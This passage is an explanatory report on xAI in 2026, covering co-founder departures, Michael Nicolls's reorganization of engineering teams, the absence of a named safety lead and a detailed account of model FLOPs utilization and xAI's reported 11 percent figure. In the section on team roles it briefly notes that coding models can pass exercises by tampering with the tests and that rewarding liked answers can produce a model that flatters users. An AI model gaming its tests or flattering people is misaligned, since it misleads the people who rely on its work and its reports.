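Musk gave a gentler explanation in February, when he told staff that some people suit the early stage of a company better than the later ones. This is often true of startups, but the explanation is less convincing here because that same month he chose three of the co-founders, Pohlen, Kroiss and Zhang, to lead groups in the new structure. All three left within seven weeks.

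Burnout was a problem at xAI, but it is difficult to tie to particular co-founders. The *Financial Times* reported that researchers kept leaving because of Musk's "extremely hardcore" demands, without naming them. The clearest case is Yang, who resigned because of Lyme disease and said that intense work had brought out the symptoms, according to the Chinese technology site DoNews (2026). He stayed on as an informal adviser, which suggests that he had not fallen out with Musk.

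There is less evidence of unrealistic deadlines. Nolan mentioned tensions inside xAI over technical demands and the pace of product development, and The Next Web linked Ba's resignation to demands for better model performance, but both were repeating what others had reported. In a friendly farewell, Ba thanked Musk, promised to stay close to the team and wrote that he wanted "to recalibrate my gradient on the big picture", a joke about the calculation used to adjust a model during training. He also predicted that AI systems able to improve themselves would probably arrive within twelve months, according to The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026). Since he believed this and still left a company with some of the world's largest computing clusters, he was probably unhappy with something there, although people who leave on good terms rarely say what.

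The idea that co-founders left to sell their shares comes mainly from Charles Elson, a corporate governance expert. He told Business Insider that people leave a company before a share sale either because they are "cashing out", which implies that they think the price is high, or because they have lost faith in its management. The merger made cashing out easier by letting some executives take cash for their xAI shares. Zhang's $100 million investment in Epochal shows that at least one co-founder was very rich by November, but it doesn't show that anyone left for the money. Startup employees usually earn their shares over several years, so someone interested only in money would often do better to stay, particularly with a public listing three months away. Elson's two explanations also apply only to people who chose to leave, and Zhang had little choice.

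Better offers from rivals certainly drew away some of xAI's researchers. Meta had reportedly offered as much as $300 million over four years to keep its top people, which gives an idea of what a well-known researcher could ask for in 2026. But the co-founders' known destinations lend little support to this explanation. Kosic went straight to a rival lab in 2024, but Zhang, Dai and Kroiss, who could presumably have had their pick of employers, started a company with Zhang's own money eight months after leaving. They seem to have still wanted to build AI, but no longer at xAI.

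### Was this Tesla again?

Musk's comparison with Tesla has some basis. According to Business Insider, he forced out Martin Eberhard, a Tesla co-founder and its first chief executive, and another co-founder, Marc Tarpenning, left soon afterward. Two more chief executives served before Musk took the job in 2008. Tesla later became the most valuable car company in the world.

Musk had used similar methods at Tesla. An engineer who worked there around the time of its 2010 share sale remembered frequent changes of executives and weekly visits from Musk, who went from desk to desk asking people to explain their work. Those who failed to convince him lost their jobs. The engineer said staff saw the share sale as almost a distraction. At xAI, Musk left much of the questioning to managers from his other companies.

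Several outsiders thought the approach would work less well this time. Tesla had few competitors in electric cars in its early years and could withstand some chaos. xAI was competing with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which were improving their models every few months, and its employees could leave much more easily. The Next Web argued that Musk's style gets extraordinary results in hardware engineering but suits research badly, because the best researchers have plenty of other offers and little patience for instability. It concluded that xAI's problems were organizational, and that money could not rebuild a research culture after the people who created it had left.

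Elson also said that the real asset of a firm like xAI is "the intellectual capital of those who put it together", not its equipment. Paul Nary, who studies mergers at the University of Pennsylvania, agreed that the top AI researchers were probably the most valuable part of the company. xAI is an odd example for this argument, since few companies have ever owned so much equipment. Still, competitors can buy the same chips but not a team's memory of its own training runs, such as which mixtures of data it tried and why it gave up on a promising design. Much of that is never written down, so a new team may have to repeat expensive experiments to relearn it.

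A company can survive losing its founders. Most of OpenAI's founders have left, and it is still one of the leading AI developers. But they left over many years, so other experienced people had time to take over. xAI lost eight co-founders in about ten weeks, along with many of the engineers who might have replaced them.

Franco Granda, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, understood why investors might not worry, since Musk is "known to do things like this and things still work", but he doubted whether anyone could get away with it in AI. He also called xAI a "hemorrhaging business" that added risk to SpaceX just as the share sale was bringing closer scrutiny. SpaceX filed confidentially for that sale on 1 April, five days after Nordeen left. Nary noted that companies normally try to keep their best people in the months before a listing, and that Musk had done nearly the opposite. He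 did not rule out that it might work, saying that "the same rules don't always apply to a Musk company".

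## Michael Nicolls becomes president and names new team leaders, April 2026

In the second week of April 2026, Michael Nicolls reorganized xAI's engineering teams in a memo to staff. Musk had divided the company into four product groups eight weeks earlier and had spent much of March removing people. Nicolls chose who would take over their jobs and changed how the work was divided.

### The memo

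Nearly everything known about the memo comes from *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO*, an article by a Business Insider reporter who saw it. Nicolls told staff that xAI was "clearly behind" its competitors and was working to catch up as quickly as possible. He called the training performance of its computers "embarrassingly low" and planned to improve it significantly within two months. The changes took effect immediately, and the company was working on job titles that better described people's work.

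Business Insider quoted only those two phrases from the memo. The reporter probably wrote the article's short explanations of each team's work, since AI engineers already know what pre-training is.

Business Insider attributed Nicolls's new title, president of xAI, to one person with knowledge of the change rather than to the memo. Unnamed people also described cuts to the recruiting team and engineers from Tesla and SpaceX helping at xAI's Palo Alto office. A single anonymous source is weak support for a title, but The Information wrote in an organization chart dated 7 May that Nicolls "is now in charge of xAI", so there is little doubt about his authority.

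The new job titles mattered more than they would at most companies. News reports in March had differed on whether Manuel Kroiss or Guodong Zhang ran pre-training, and former executives had complained in 2025 that xAI had no formal chain of command.

"Clearly behind" was a fair description, especially in coding. The Next Web's *Elon Musk is tearing xAI down to build it back up* reported that xAI employees had told the *Financial Times* that Grok trailed Claude Code and Codex on coding benchmarks. Two weeks after the memo, Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) reported that some xAI staff were writing code with Anthropic's Claude instead of Grok, and that some SpaceX engineers had been slow to adopt Grok because it was less effective than rival tools. xAI had spent months trying to sell Grok to businesses for coding. Because its employees had every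 reason to prefer their own product, their use of Claude is stronger evidence than a benchmark that Grok was behind.

xAI was also behind with the public, though less embarrassingly. Traffic to Grok's website was growing in February but remained "a distant third globally", according to NDTV's *Elon Musk Reorganises xAI After SpaceX Merger*. Third place is respectable for a company that started so late.

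### From radar to Starlink

Nicolls is an electrical engineer with a doctorate from Cornell. The Org's *Michael Nicolls* lists a postdoctoral post at the Arecibo Observatory in 2006, followed by almost ten years at the research institute SRI International. There he developed radars, small satellites and other instruments for studying the upper atmosphere, according to the US Office of Space Commerce's biography, *Michael Nicolls*. In December 2015 he co-founded LeoLabs, which tracks objects in orbit. As its chief technical officer, he led the development of its radars and the data platform behind its space safety services.

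He moved to SpaceX around November 2020 and rose from director of the Starlink network to vice president for Starlink engineering, and later to senior vice president. His teams designed the satellites, user terminals and ground equipment, wrote the software that runs the network, and operated the satellites.

According to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*, Starlink brought in most of SpaceX's revenue in 2025, and by the end of March 2026 it had about 10.3 million subscribers in 164 countries and more than 9,600 satellites deployed. SpaceX estimates that a satellite lasts three to five years, so it has to build and launch roughly 2,000 to 3,200 replacements a year to keep the network from shrinking.

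SpaceX has also cut its manufacturing costs. The cost per unit of capacity fell by about two-thirds between the first generation of broadband satellites and the V2 Mini, and the average cost of making a customer's Starlink kit has fallen by 59 percent since 2022. Thousands of people did this work, and Nicolls ran Starlink engineering for only part of the period, but he knew how to manage this kind of improvement.

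Some of this experience applied directly to a GPU cluster. Starlink's satellites exchange data through more than 23,000 lasers, and its software has to keep traffic moving when individual machines fail. xAI had to do much the same with hundreds of thousands of chips. Nicolls also had rare experience in building satellites in large numbers, which would be useful if SpaceX ever put data centers in orbit.

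Nicolls's biographies mention no work on AI models. He was not among the three executive officers SpaceX listed for 2025, who were Musk, president Gwynne Shotwell and finance chief Bret Johnsen. He was a senior engineering manager whom Musk had trusted with one difficult business, Starlink, and who now had another, xAI. The Information still used his SpaceX title in May, so he seems to have kept his Starlink job.

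### The new team leaders

Business Insider named eleven people in charge of nine areas. A dash means that the article gave no earlier employer.

| Area | Leader | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Devendra Chaplot | Facebook AI Research, Mistral, Thinking Machines Lab; joined xAI in March |
| Model factory and tooling | Aman Madaan | Head of xAI's Grok group since February |
| Post-training and reinforcement learning | Aditya Gupta | – |
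| Post-training for Grok Code | Beibin Li | Microsoft, Meta |
| Image and video training | Xuhui Jia and Yukun Zhu | Google DeepMind (Jia); – (Zhu) |
| Product | Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg | Cursor; joined xAI in March |
| Physical infrastructure | Jake Palmer | – |
| Compute infrastructure | Daniel Dueri | Director of software engineering at SpaceX |
| Data | Matt Monson | Director of Starlink software at SpaceX |

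Chaplot's appointment was probably the most important for future Grok models, because every other team depends on the pre-trained model. He studied computer science at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay and earned a doctorate in machine learning at Carnegie Mellon, according to Open Magazine's *Elon Musk welcomes IIT Bombay graduate Devendra Singh Chaplot to xAI team*. He worked at Facebook's AI research lab and then at Mistral. According to the Chinese news site Huanqiu, at Mistral he led the training of the language models Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and Mistral Large, and the development of Pixtral 12B, which also handles images.

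FinTech Weekly's *xAI's Superintelligence Push Just Got a Co-Founder of Mistral AI* calls him a co-founder of Mistral, but Open Magazine and New India Abroad describe him as a research scientist there, which is more likely to be right. In early 2025 he joined the founding team of Thinking Machines Lab, the startup of former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati.

His experience suited the job, but SpaceX planned models hundreds of times larger than Mistral 7B. Mistral 7B has about seven billion parameters, and SpaceX expected its next Grok models to grow toward "multiple trillions". Much of what a researcher learns about data and design from a small model also applies to a large one. But training a very large model takes far more chips and more time, so hardware fails more often during the run and a wrong decision wastes much more money.

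Milich and Ginsberg had arrived at xAI on 12 March. Chaplot had announced his move there on 14 March, less than four weeks before the memo. Three of the eleven leaders therefore had to learn how the company worked while changing it, although they had also played no part in its earlier quarrels.

Madaan, the last remaining of Musk's February group leaders, moved from the main Grok model and its voice feature to the tools that all the model teams would use.

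Nicolls put SpaceX people in charge of two of the areas, compute infrastructure and data, and left model training to AI researchers. This was sensible for compute, where a good software engineer from another field can contribute quickly. It was riskier for data, because although moving huge collections of text and code is a software problem, deciding which of it will improve a model takes experience with training models. The managers Musk had sent from SpaceX and Tesla in March reportedly blamed poor training data for some of xAI's trouble with coding, and one of Starlink's software directors now had to fix that data.

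In June, xAI put another Starlink engineer, Jack Garabedian, in charge of its human data team, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026). The team includes hundreds of experts who train Grok in subjects from finance to science. AllMind's *Musk Turns to Loyalists to Rebuild xAI Ahead of SpaceX IPO*, a machine-written summary of a Bloomberg article, reports that Musk also drew executives from Tesla, Neuralink and his circle of venture investors.

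### What each team does

Work on a new model starts with data. Monson's team has to obtain text, code and images, record where they came from and convert them into a form the other teams can use. Chaplot's team then decides how much of each kind to include, how large to make the model and how to arrange its parts. Testing every idea at full size would take too long, so researchers train a series of small models, see how the results change with size, and estimate how a large one would perform. Much of the skill is in judging which results from small models will also apply to large ones.

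During the run, Palmer is responsible for the buildings, power and cooling, while Dueri is responsible for the network and the software that keeps the GPUs busy.

Gupta's team takes the pre-trained model and shapes its behavior. Gupta has to decide what counts as a good answer, which is easy for arithmetic but hard for medical advice or jokes. Too much emphasis on answers people like can also produce a model that flatters them.

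Li led a separate post-training team for code because training a model to code needs its own infrastructure. A typical exercise gives the model a software project with a bug. The model reads and edits the files and runs the program, and an automatic test checks the fix. Engineers have to build thousands of these exercises, isolate each one from outside systems and make sure the model can't pass by tampering with the test. xAI was furthest behind in coding, so it made sense to have one leader work only on this.

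Nicolls also gave image and video models their own leaders, but didn't separate pre-training from post-training for them. Unlike language models, many of these models start with random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears, so a specialist in text can't simply take over the job.

The product team turns the models into products. Milich and Ginsberg were to oversee the main Grok chatbot, Grok Voice and Grok Imagine. Business Insider didn't list Grok Code among their responsibilities, although both men had come from a company that makes a code editor. They probably worked on it anyway, since xAI had recruited them to fix its coding tools.

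### Why a model factory needs its own team

One of the nine areas is the "model factory", which Business Insider described as the infrastructure, data pipelines and training workflows for developing and improving models.

An AI company runs many experiments, most of them small, and each involves the same chores. Someone has to choose a version of the data, clean it and remove duplicates. Software must start the job on the right number of GPUs and regularly save copies of the model, called checkpoints, so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. Then someone has to test the result and record exactly how the team produced it.

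If every group writes its own software for these chores, the company pays for the same work several times, and the groups' results become hard to compare. Suppose the pre-training team finds that a new data mixture makes a model better at programming, but the coding team sees no improvement. If they used different tests, they can't tell whether the conflicting results come from the data or the tests. A factory team gives everyone the same tools. It can also speed up handovers, because engineers don't have to convert files and rewrite scripts before a new pre-trained model goes through the standard tests and into post-training.

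Shared tools are easy to neglect when they are nobody's main job, because researchers get credit for better models but seldom for a better way to store checkpoints. Unlike Madaan, who had no product of his own to favor, Kroiss had run the shared infrastructure alongside coding, so every engineer he assigned to help the image group was one fewer working on the product Musk was most unhappy about.

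A factory suits work that people repeat many times, but some research is valuable because nobody has done it before. A researcher with an unusual idea may find that the standard tools don't support it and that the team responsible for them has a long list of other requests. Madaan would have to leave people enough freedom to work around his system.

Madaan's responsibility for infrastructure and data pipelines also seemed to overlap with the work of Dueri, who had compute infrastructure, and Monson, who had data. The natural division would be for Dueri to keep the machines running, Monson to decide what data to collect and Madaan to write the software that connects researchers to the machines and data. Even then, any of them could be at fault for a slow training run.

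### From products to stages of training

SatNews' *SpaceX Consolidates xAI Operations Amid Co-Founder Departures and Cultural Realignment* (2026) described Musk's February structure as "modular" and "product-driven", and as an attempt to adapt a company rooted in research to SpaceX's faster engineering culture. Each group's leader was responsible for its products. Nicolls kept a product team but divided the other responsibilities by stage of training and by the resources that training needs.

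The difference is clearest in coding, where the February plan had made Kroiss responsible for delivering a good model and provided most of the means to do it. The April plan divided that work among Monson for data, Chaplot for pre-training, Madaan for tools, Li for post-training and Dueri for the computers. Milich and Ginsberg would presumably build the parts customers saw.

This arrangement has advantages for a company that is behind. Chaplot could work on one strong pre-trained model for all of xAI's language products. People with the same skills would work together and learn from one another, and someone would finally be responsible for problems that affected every product, such as an inefficient cluster.

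But when a product fails, it is harder to say who is responsible. If Grok still wrote poor code in the summer, Li could blame the pre-trained model, Chaplot the data and Monson the lack of time. Only Nicolls or Musk could settle the argument. The April structure therefore needed a strong manager at the top more than the February one did, and one who understood training well enough to judge these explanations.

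Both plans mixed the two kinds. In April Nicolls still treated code, images and video as special cases. Macrohard had been one of the four groups in February, but Business Insider named no leader for it in April, which fits the earlier report that xAI had paused the project.

### No reported post for safety

Safety was not one of the nine areas. Jimmy Ba had led both research and safety until he left in February, and Business Insider did not mention a successor in either role.

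Post-training covers part of the safety work. Gupta's team would teach Grok which requests to refuse, and Jia and Zhu could train the image and video models not to produce sexualized pictures of real people. But the people who train a model are under pressure to release it and want it to do well on the tests that customers notice. A separate safety team can look for dangerous behavior without that conflict of interest, and its leader can argue for delaying a release.

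The omission suggests that safety wasn't among Nicolls's first priorities. xAI may still have had a safety team, since the article was about engineering and The Information's chart of SpaceX and xAI listed more than 50 executives, so someone further down may have been responsible for safety. This was a poor time to leave safety out, because several countries had recently blocked Grok over sexualized deepfakes and SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public.

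### Was an operations executive the right choice?

Musk had a good reason to appoint someone like Nicolls, because many of xAI's known faults were management failures that could be fixed without a scientific discovery. The company had bought an enormous number of GPUs and was getting too little useful training out of them. It had dismissed data annotators before hiring the specialists meant to replace them, and its team leaders changed every few weeks.

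xAI also needed someone between Musk and the engineers. Business Insider reported that he had at times managed dozens of people directly. At SpaceX he had only four direct reports, according to Peterson (2026), in *SpaceX*, an organization chart published in February. As Wayt, in *The People Running Elon Musk’s xAI*, reported in 2025, Musk's closer attention to the company had led to frequent reorganizations, demotions and firings. A president whom he trusted could give the teams some stability, provided that Musk let him. Business Insider didn't report whether the new leaders answered to Nicolls or still to Musk, and the benefit of the appointment depended heavily on this.

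The upcoming share sale was probably also a factor in Nicolls's appointment. According to some reports, it was expected to value SpaceX at more than $2 trillion. Investors who liked Starlink would be glad to see one of its managers take over the part of the company that was losing the most money.

The main objection is that AI research doesn't respond to management the way manufacturing does. Starlink's engineers could measure the cost of a terminal and work steadily to lower it, but a pre-training team may have five plausible ideas and enough computing for only one. Nicolls had spent a decade at SRI and could probably recognize a badly designed experiment, but he didn't have the experience needed to judge which language model design was worth several months of Colossus 2.

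He could leave such choices to Chaplot, but only for pre-training. Many of the hardest decisions involve several teams, such as how to divide the GPUs between a larger pre-trained model and more reinforcement learning. Sam Altman isn't a researcher either, but OpenAI has long had a chief scientist to help make these decisions. xAI had no publicly known equivalent after Ba left.

Recruiting was also a problem. Leading researchers can choose their employer, and many want to work for someone whose scientific judgment they admire. The combination with SpaceX evidently attracted some people, including Chaplot, who praised Musk as "a leader who understands hardware at the deepest level" when he announced his move. But more people were leaving. By May at least seven former employees had joined Thinking Machines Lab, the company Chaplot had just left, and at least 11 had gone to Meta, according to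 AI Directory's *Report over 50 employees left SpaceXAI since February*. Many of them may have decided to leave before Nicolls took over, and some had shares to sell, so their departures aren't evidence that researchers objected to him personally. Still, the losses meant that xAI badly needed to recruit, and it had just cut several of its recruiters.

Nicolls was a good choice to fix the computers and give people clear jobs, but Musk should also have found a senior scientist to share the work. Fixing the computers was the easiest part of Nicolls's task to check, because he had promised much better training performance by early June.

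## Why xAI's training performance was called "embarrassingly low"

In his April memo, Nicolls called xAI's training performance "embarrassingly low" and said he planned to improve it significantly within two months, but the Business Insider article on the memo gave no figure. By the beginning of May, The Information had reported that xAI's model FLOPs utilization, or MFU, had been around 11 percent "in recent weeks". MFU is the useful arithmetic done in training as a share of the chips' theoretical maximum. xAI had about 500,000 Nvidia GPUs at the time. A researcher at a rival company said that most of xAI's competitors found it hard to get past 40 percent, but that 11 percent was appallingly low.

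The 11 percent figure comes from one unnamed person who saw the data in an internal memo, which The Information treated as the one Business Insider had described. The researcher worked for a competitor and had no incentive to judge xAI favorably. Still, xAI's own president had used stronger language than "below average", which a figure of 11 percent would explain.

Mujtaba retold the story for the hardware site Wccftech in *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs*, with different details. He wrote that xAI had 550,000 H100 and H200 GPUs and was aiming for 50 percent, but gave no date for that target. He credited the overall report to The Information but gave no source for these specific details, so they are second-hand.

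The description of the chips is almost certainly wrong. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that Colossus 1 held about 200,000 H100s and H200s, and xAI was filling Colossus 2 with newer chips. The total may come from Musk's July 2025 post on X, which said the first batch of chips for Colossus 2 would be 550,000 GB200s and GB300s.

### What MFU measures

Every AI chip has a theoretical top speed. For the H100 it is 989 trillion operations a second, using numbers stored in 16 bits. Training never reaches it, and MFU shows how close a system gets. Chowdhery and colleagues at Google introduced the measure in *PaLM* (2022), a paper on the language model of that name. In its simple form it is:

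MFU = (6 × active parameters × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per second of one chip)

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training requires per active parameter for each token. To predict the next token, the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. "Active" matters because many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many specialized parts, or experts. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for any one token. The full formula also includes attention, the step in which the model compares tokens with one another, which takes a lot of computation for long documents.

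MFU counts only the operations that training requires in principle, so if the software repeats a calculation to save memory, the repeat doesn't count. This makes MFU a fairer measure than counting everything the chips did.

Google reported 46.2 percent for PaLM, which it trained on 6,144 of its own chips, and estimated that OpenAI had reached 21.3 percent with GPT-3 in 2020. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 38 to 43 percent on up to 16,384 H100s. Mujtaba gives 46 percent for Google and 43 percent for Meta, as if these were current rates for their whole fleets. His figures probably come from the two companies' papers, since they match so closely. If so, they describe single training runs, from four and two years earlier, on far fewer chips than xAI had.

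The norm had changed little by 2026. In *xAI and 10X Training*, an article for the training-software company Ceramic, Costello (2026) put the usual result on H100s at about 40 percent, with some developers boasting of nearly 50. Ceramic claims more than 80 percent on Nvidia's newer B200s, but the published test behind that claim used a small model on eight chips, where most of the difficulties of a giant cluster don't arise.

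To see how much MFU matters, suppose a company wants to train a model with one trillion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens. By the formula, that takes 6 × 10¹² × 5 × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The company has 100,000 H100s, which together could perform at most 9.89 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.

| MFU | Tokens per second | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent (unreachable) | 16.5 million | 35 days |
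| 50 percent | 8.2 million | 70 days |
| 40 percent | 6.6 million | 88 days |
| 11 percent | 1.8 million | 319 days |

If the run began on New Year's Day, it would end in late March at 40 percent utilization and in mid-November at 11 percent. A company would train a smaller model or use less data rather than wait that long, and would end up with a worse model than its chips could have produced. So xAI could own more GPUs than a competitor and still train a weaker model.

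### Idle chips and slow chips

With an MFU of 11 percent, all of xAI's GPUs could still have been running day and night. Ordinary monitoring software counts a GPU as busy whenever it is running a program, even if its arithmetic units are mostly waiting for data. Mujtaba wrote that xAI was using only 11 percent of its GPUs, roughly the equivalent of 60,000, which is a common misreading of MFU.

The figure of 60,000 is also misleading because it compares xAI's GPUs with chips running at 100 percent, which nobody achieves. xAI's 550,000 chips running at 11 percent do the work of about 151,000 running at the normal 40 percent, or about 138,000 if The Information's count of 500,000 is right. Either number is a poor return on the money, but more than twice 60,000.

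xAI's performance could also look better depending on which peak speed it was measured against. Recent chips can calculate with 8-bit numbers as well as 16-bit ones, which is less precise but roughly twice as fast, so a company has to choose which peak to divide by. A run that reaches 22 percent of the 16-bit peak reaches only 11 percent of the 8-bit peak. Nobody has reported which peak xAI used.

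Nvidia's benchmarks show how large the effect can be. In 2026 it trained DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GB300s at 1,648 trillion useful operations per second per chip, up from 606 trillion in earlier tests on GB200s. Both chips have peaks of roughly 2,500 trillion operations per second in 16-bit and 5,000 trillion in 8-bit. The earlier result was therefore about 24 percent of the 16-bit peak or 12 percent of the 8-bit peak, and the later one was about 66 or 33 percent.

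If xAI measured its performance against the 8-bit peak, it was doing about as well as Nvidia had at first with a mixture-of-experts model on new chips. Since the peaks hardly changed, Nvidia must have gained most of its speed from better software and the GB300's larger memory. That would be encouraging for xAI, because software can be fixed. But this reading is charitable, since the rival researcher and Nicolls presumably both knew how the industry measures MFU and still thought xAI's performance was dreadful.

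### How a cluster loses computing power

A cluster can lose computing power in several ways at once. Nobody has published a breakdown for xAI, so how much each one contributed isn't publicly known.

Communication between chips is the most obvious problem. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so engineers split it up. They can give each group of chips a few of the model's layers, divide the calculations inside a layer, or put different experts on different chips. All of these methods require chips to exchange results, and a chip waiting for a result sits idle unless the software gives it something else to calculate. Costello estimates that avoiding one common delay, which arises when chips share the work inside a layer, saves about 10 percent. He also estimates that spreading experts over many chips takes eight times as much network traffic as dividing up a layer.

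Adding chips makes this worse. Training proceeds in batches, and after each batch the chips combine their results and update the parameters. Engineers can't keep enlarging the batches to match the cluster, because beyond a certain size extra tokens barely improve the update. In one of Costello's examples, 256,000 GPUs share a batch of 64 million tokens, which leaves about 250 tokens for each GPU. Each GPU finishes its share quickly and then has to communicate again. Doubling the number of chips therefore doesn't usually double the speed of a run. The problem was hardest for xAI because it had bet on building the largest clusters.

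Memory causes two further losses. A modern GPU can do arithmetic much faster than it can fetch numbers from memory. Costello calculates that a chip has to apply each group of parameters to at least 256 tokens at a time to keep its arithmetic units busy. This is difficult in a mixture-of-experts model. If each expert handles one token in 32, it gets only four from a group of 128. One solution is to pool the tokens from all 72 GPUs in one of Nvidia's newer racks, which gives each expert 288.

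Chips also run out of memory. During training, the software stores intermediate results that it later uses to work out how to adjust the parameters. When there is no room, it discards some and calculates them again. In the PaLM run, Google's chips reached 57.8 percent of their peak with this repeated work included, and an MFU of 46.2 percent without it.

Chips also lose time waiting for one another. When engineers divide a model by layers, a batch moves through the groups of chips like cars on an assembly line, so the last group is idle at the start and the first is idle at the end. With *p* groups and a batch cut into *m* pieces, chips in a simple arrangement are idle for (*p* − 1) ÷ (*m* + *p* − 1) of the time. With 16 groups and 32 pieces, that is 32 percent. Cutting the batch into 128 pieces lowers it to 10 percent, but smaller pieces contain fewer tokens, which makes the memory problem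 worse. A single slow or overheated chip can also hold up thousands of others, as can an expert that receives far more tokens than the rest.

Hardware also breaks down. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 GPUs would stop every half hour. Each time, the software has to find the faulty part, load the last saved copy of the model and repeat the work done since then. Meta still kept its training productive more than 90 percent of the time. Unless xAI handled failures much worse than Meta, failures explain only a small part of the gap between 40 and 11 percent.

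Slow data loading is easier to fix because CPUs can usually prepare batches in advance. If storage can't deliver the next batch in time, every GPU sits idle. Images and video load more slowly than text because the files are larger and need decoding. Mujtaba blamed xAI's data pipeline, among other things, but gave no evidence. Saving copies of the model can cause similar pauses if the software stops training during the save.

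Reinforcement learning can lower the average a great deal. The model has to produce attempts at a task before it can learn from them, and it writes each one token by token. For every token, the GPU reads a large amount of data from memory and does relatively little arithmetic with it. Running many attempts together helps at first, but the short ones finish early, leaving the GPUs working on a few long ones. If the task is to write code, the GPUs may also have to wait for ordinary processors to run the tests.

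The accounting makes reinforcement learning look worse still. Generating a token takes only two operations per active parameter, because the model isn't being adjusted, and a company that counts only the training steps leaves out generation entirely. An anonymous commenter on Hacker News argued that numbers as low as xAI's would be unsurprising if the company was doing a lot of reinforcement learning. The technical argument is sound, but the commenter didn't claim to know how xAI divided its computing.

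### One run or the whole fleet?

It's unclear whether the 11 percent applied to one training run, an average of several, or every GPU xAI owned. It can't have been one run on all 500,000 chips. BASENOR's *SpaceXAI Colossus 2 Is Training 7 AI Models at Once* (2026) cites a post from about the time of the memo in which Musk said Colossus 2 alone was training seven models.

The Information's explanation is consistent with a figure averaged over the whole fleet. Its article described training as "bursty" because researchers run an experiment on many GPUs, then use far fewer while they study the results. If each of xAI's runs reached 33 percent of its chips' peak speed, a mediocre but respectable rate, and only a third of the fleet was training at any moment, the fleet-wide average would be 11 percent. xAI could then raise the average through better scheduling, without changing its training software.

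According to *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%* (2026), a short personal summary of The Information's reporting, some teams reran completed tests to improve their usage figures. Rerunning tests makes chips look busy but does little for the efficiency of a training run. If the story is true, xAI was probably judging its teams by how busy their GPUs were.

Other evidence suggests that the runs themselves were slow. xAI had written its training software with JAX, a set of programming tools from Google. *xAI Drops JAX, Builds Custom C Training Framework*, a machine-written article on gentic.news, relayed a claim from a SemiAnalysis post that this software got less than 10 percent MFU, although Nvidia's JAX team had made xAI its priority for two years. Chips left idle between experiments would not explain that figure, because it is about the software.

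Musk also implied a low figure when he said in May that new software might be more than ten times as fast for large runs. Since MFU can't exceed 100 percent, a more than tenfold improvement requires a starting MFU below 10 percent. Costello, who regards about 80 percent as the practical limit, concluded that xAI must have been below 8 percent.

These clues may not be independent. SemiAnalysis could have heard about the same memo, and Musk is often too optimistic about what his engineers can achieve. But xAI also acted as if the runs were slow. Nicolls complained specifically about training performance, and the company responded by rewriting its training software, which would have helped little if the main problem had been idle chips. Most likely, the runs were inefficient, and gaps between experiments made overall performance worse.

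The hardware was probably not the main cause. The Information found the number especially surprising because xAI was known for setting up its GPUs the way Nvidia recommends. xAI had mostly shown that it could build a data center quickly, which is a different skill from writing software that uses it well.

### The two-month promise

Nicolls's two months ended in the second week of June. On 28 May, Tesla North's *SpaceX Ditches Python* (2026) reported that, according to Musk, the first version of a new training program was almost finished. Engineers had written it mostly in C, a programming language that gives close control of the hardware, and designed it for a specific cluster of 220,000 GB300s. xAI planned to train Grok 5 with it. A second program, also in C, would later run the finished models and handle reinforcement learning on the same chips.

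xAI stood to gain mainly from controlling where each number sits in memory and when the network sends it, which JAX largely automates. The change of language matters less, because although most AI developers write in Python, tools such as JAX translate it into fast code before the GPUs run it.

Costello says engineers can use this control to write the calculations that adjust the parameters by hand, combine many small steps into one, and time each network transfer to happen during a calculation. Costello expects most of these changes to speed up training by 5 or 10 percent each. Five of them together would make training about one and a half times as fast, taking a cluster from 11 percent to about 17. A tenfold gain would be possible only if the old software had much worse problems than lacking these refinements.

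JAX may not be the only cause. Nvidia says it has worked to make JAX run "at full speed" on GB300 systems. Nvidia has a commercial interest in saying so, but if the claim is even roughly true, some of the fault lay in how xAI had used the tools.

Costello also admits that writing everything by hand makes the code fragile and hard to change, so the method suits a company's biggest runs but is bad advice for the average researcher. It is reasonable for Grok 5, which would occupy a large cluster for a long time, but poorly suited to the small experiments used to choose Grok 5's design, because trying a different design may require an engineer to rewrite the program first. xAI would probably need both handwritten code and more flexible software, and Aman Madaan's new team for shared tools would have to make results from the two comparable.

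Nicolls's promise is hard to judge because the public parts of the memo gave no target. The 50 percent in Mujtaba's article would have put xAI among the best in the industry, but the article gave no date for it. An improvement from 11 to 20 percent would have been significant by most standards but would still have left xAI at half the usual level.

Even a published MFU figure could mislead. Costello warns that once managers make MFU a target, engineers will be tempted to raise it by using larger batches. Larger batches raise MFU by giving each chip more to do between exchanges of data, but much of the extra arithmetic teaches the model very little. He thinks this is one reason Llama 3 did worse than Chinese models trained on fewer chips. He probably overstates the case, since he puts Llama 3's batches at up to 64 million tokens and Meta's paper gives 16 million. But 16 million is still several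 times the 2 to 4 million he considers enough, and his warning is relevant to xAI, whose teams had reportedly already gamed one measure of usage.

No reliable later figure for xAI's MFU appears to have been published, so there is no public evidence that Nicolls kept his promise. With about two weeks left, Musk was still describing what the new software might do. SpaceX gave no figure on its second-quarter earnings call on 4 August, according to Statementdog's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp (SPCX) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), though it would have had good reason to tell its new shareholders if MFU had risen from 11 to 40 percent in a few months. Musk said he thought SpaceX's "efficiency of compute deployment" was the highest of anyone, but he was talking about how it built and installed computers.

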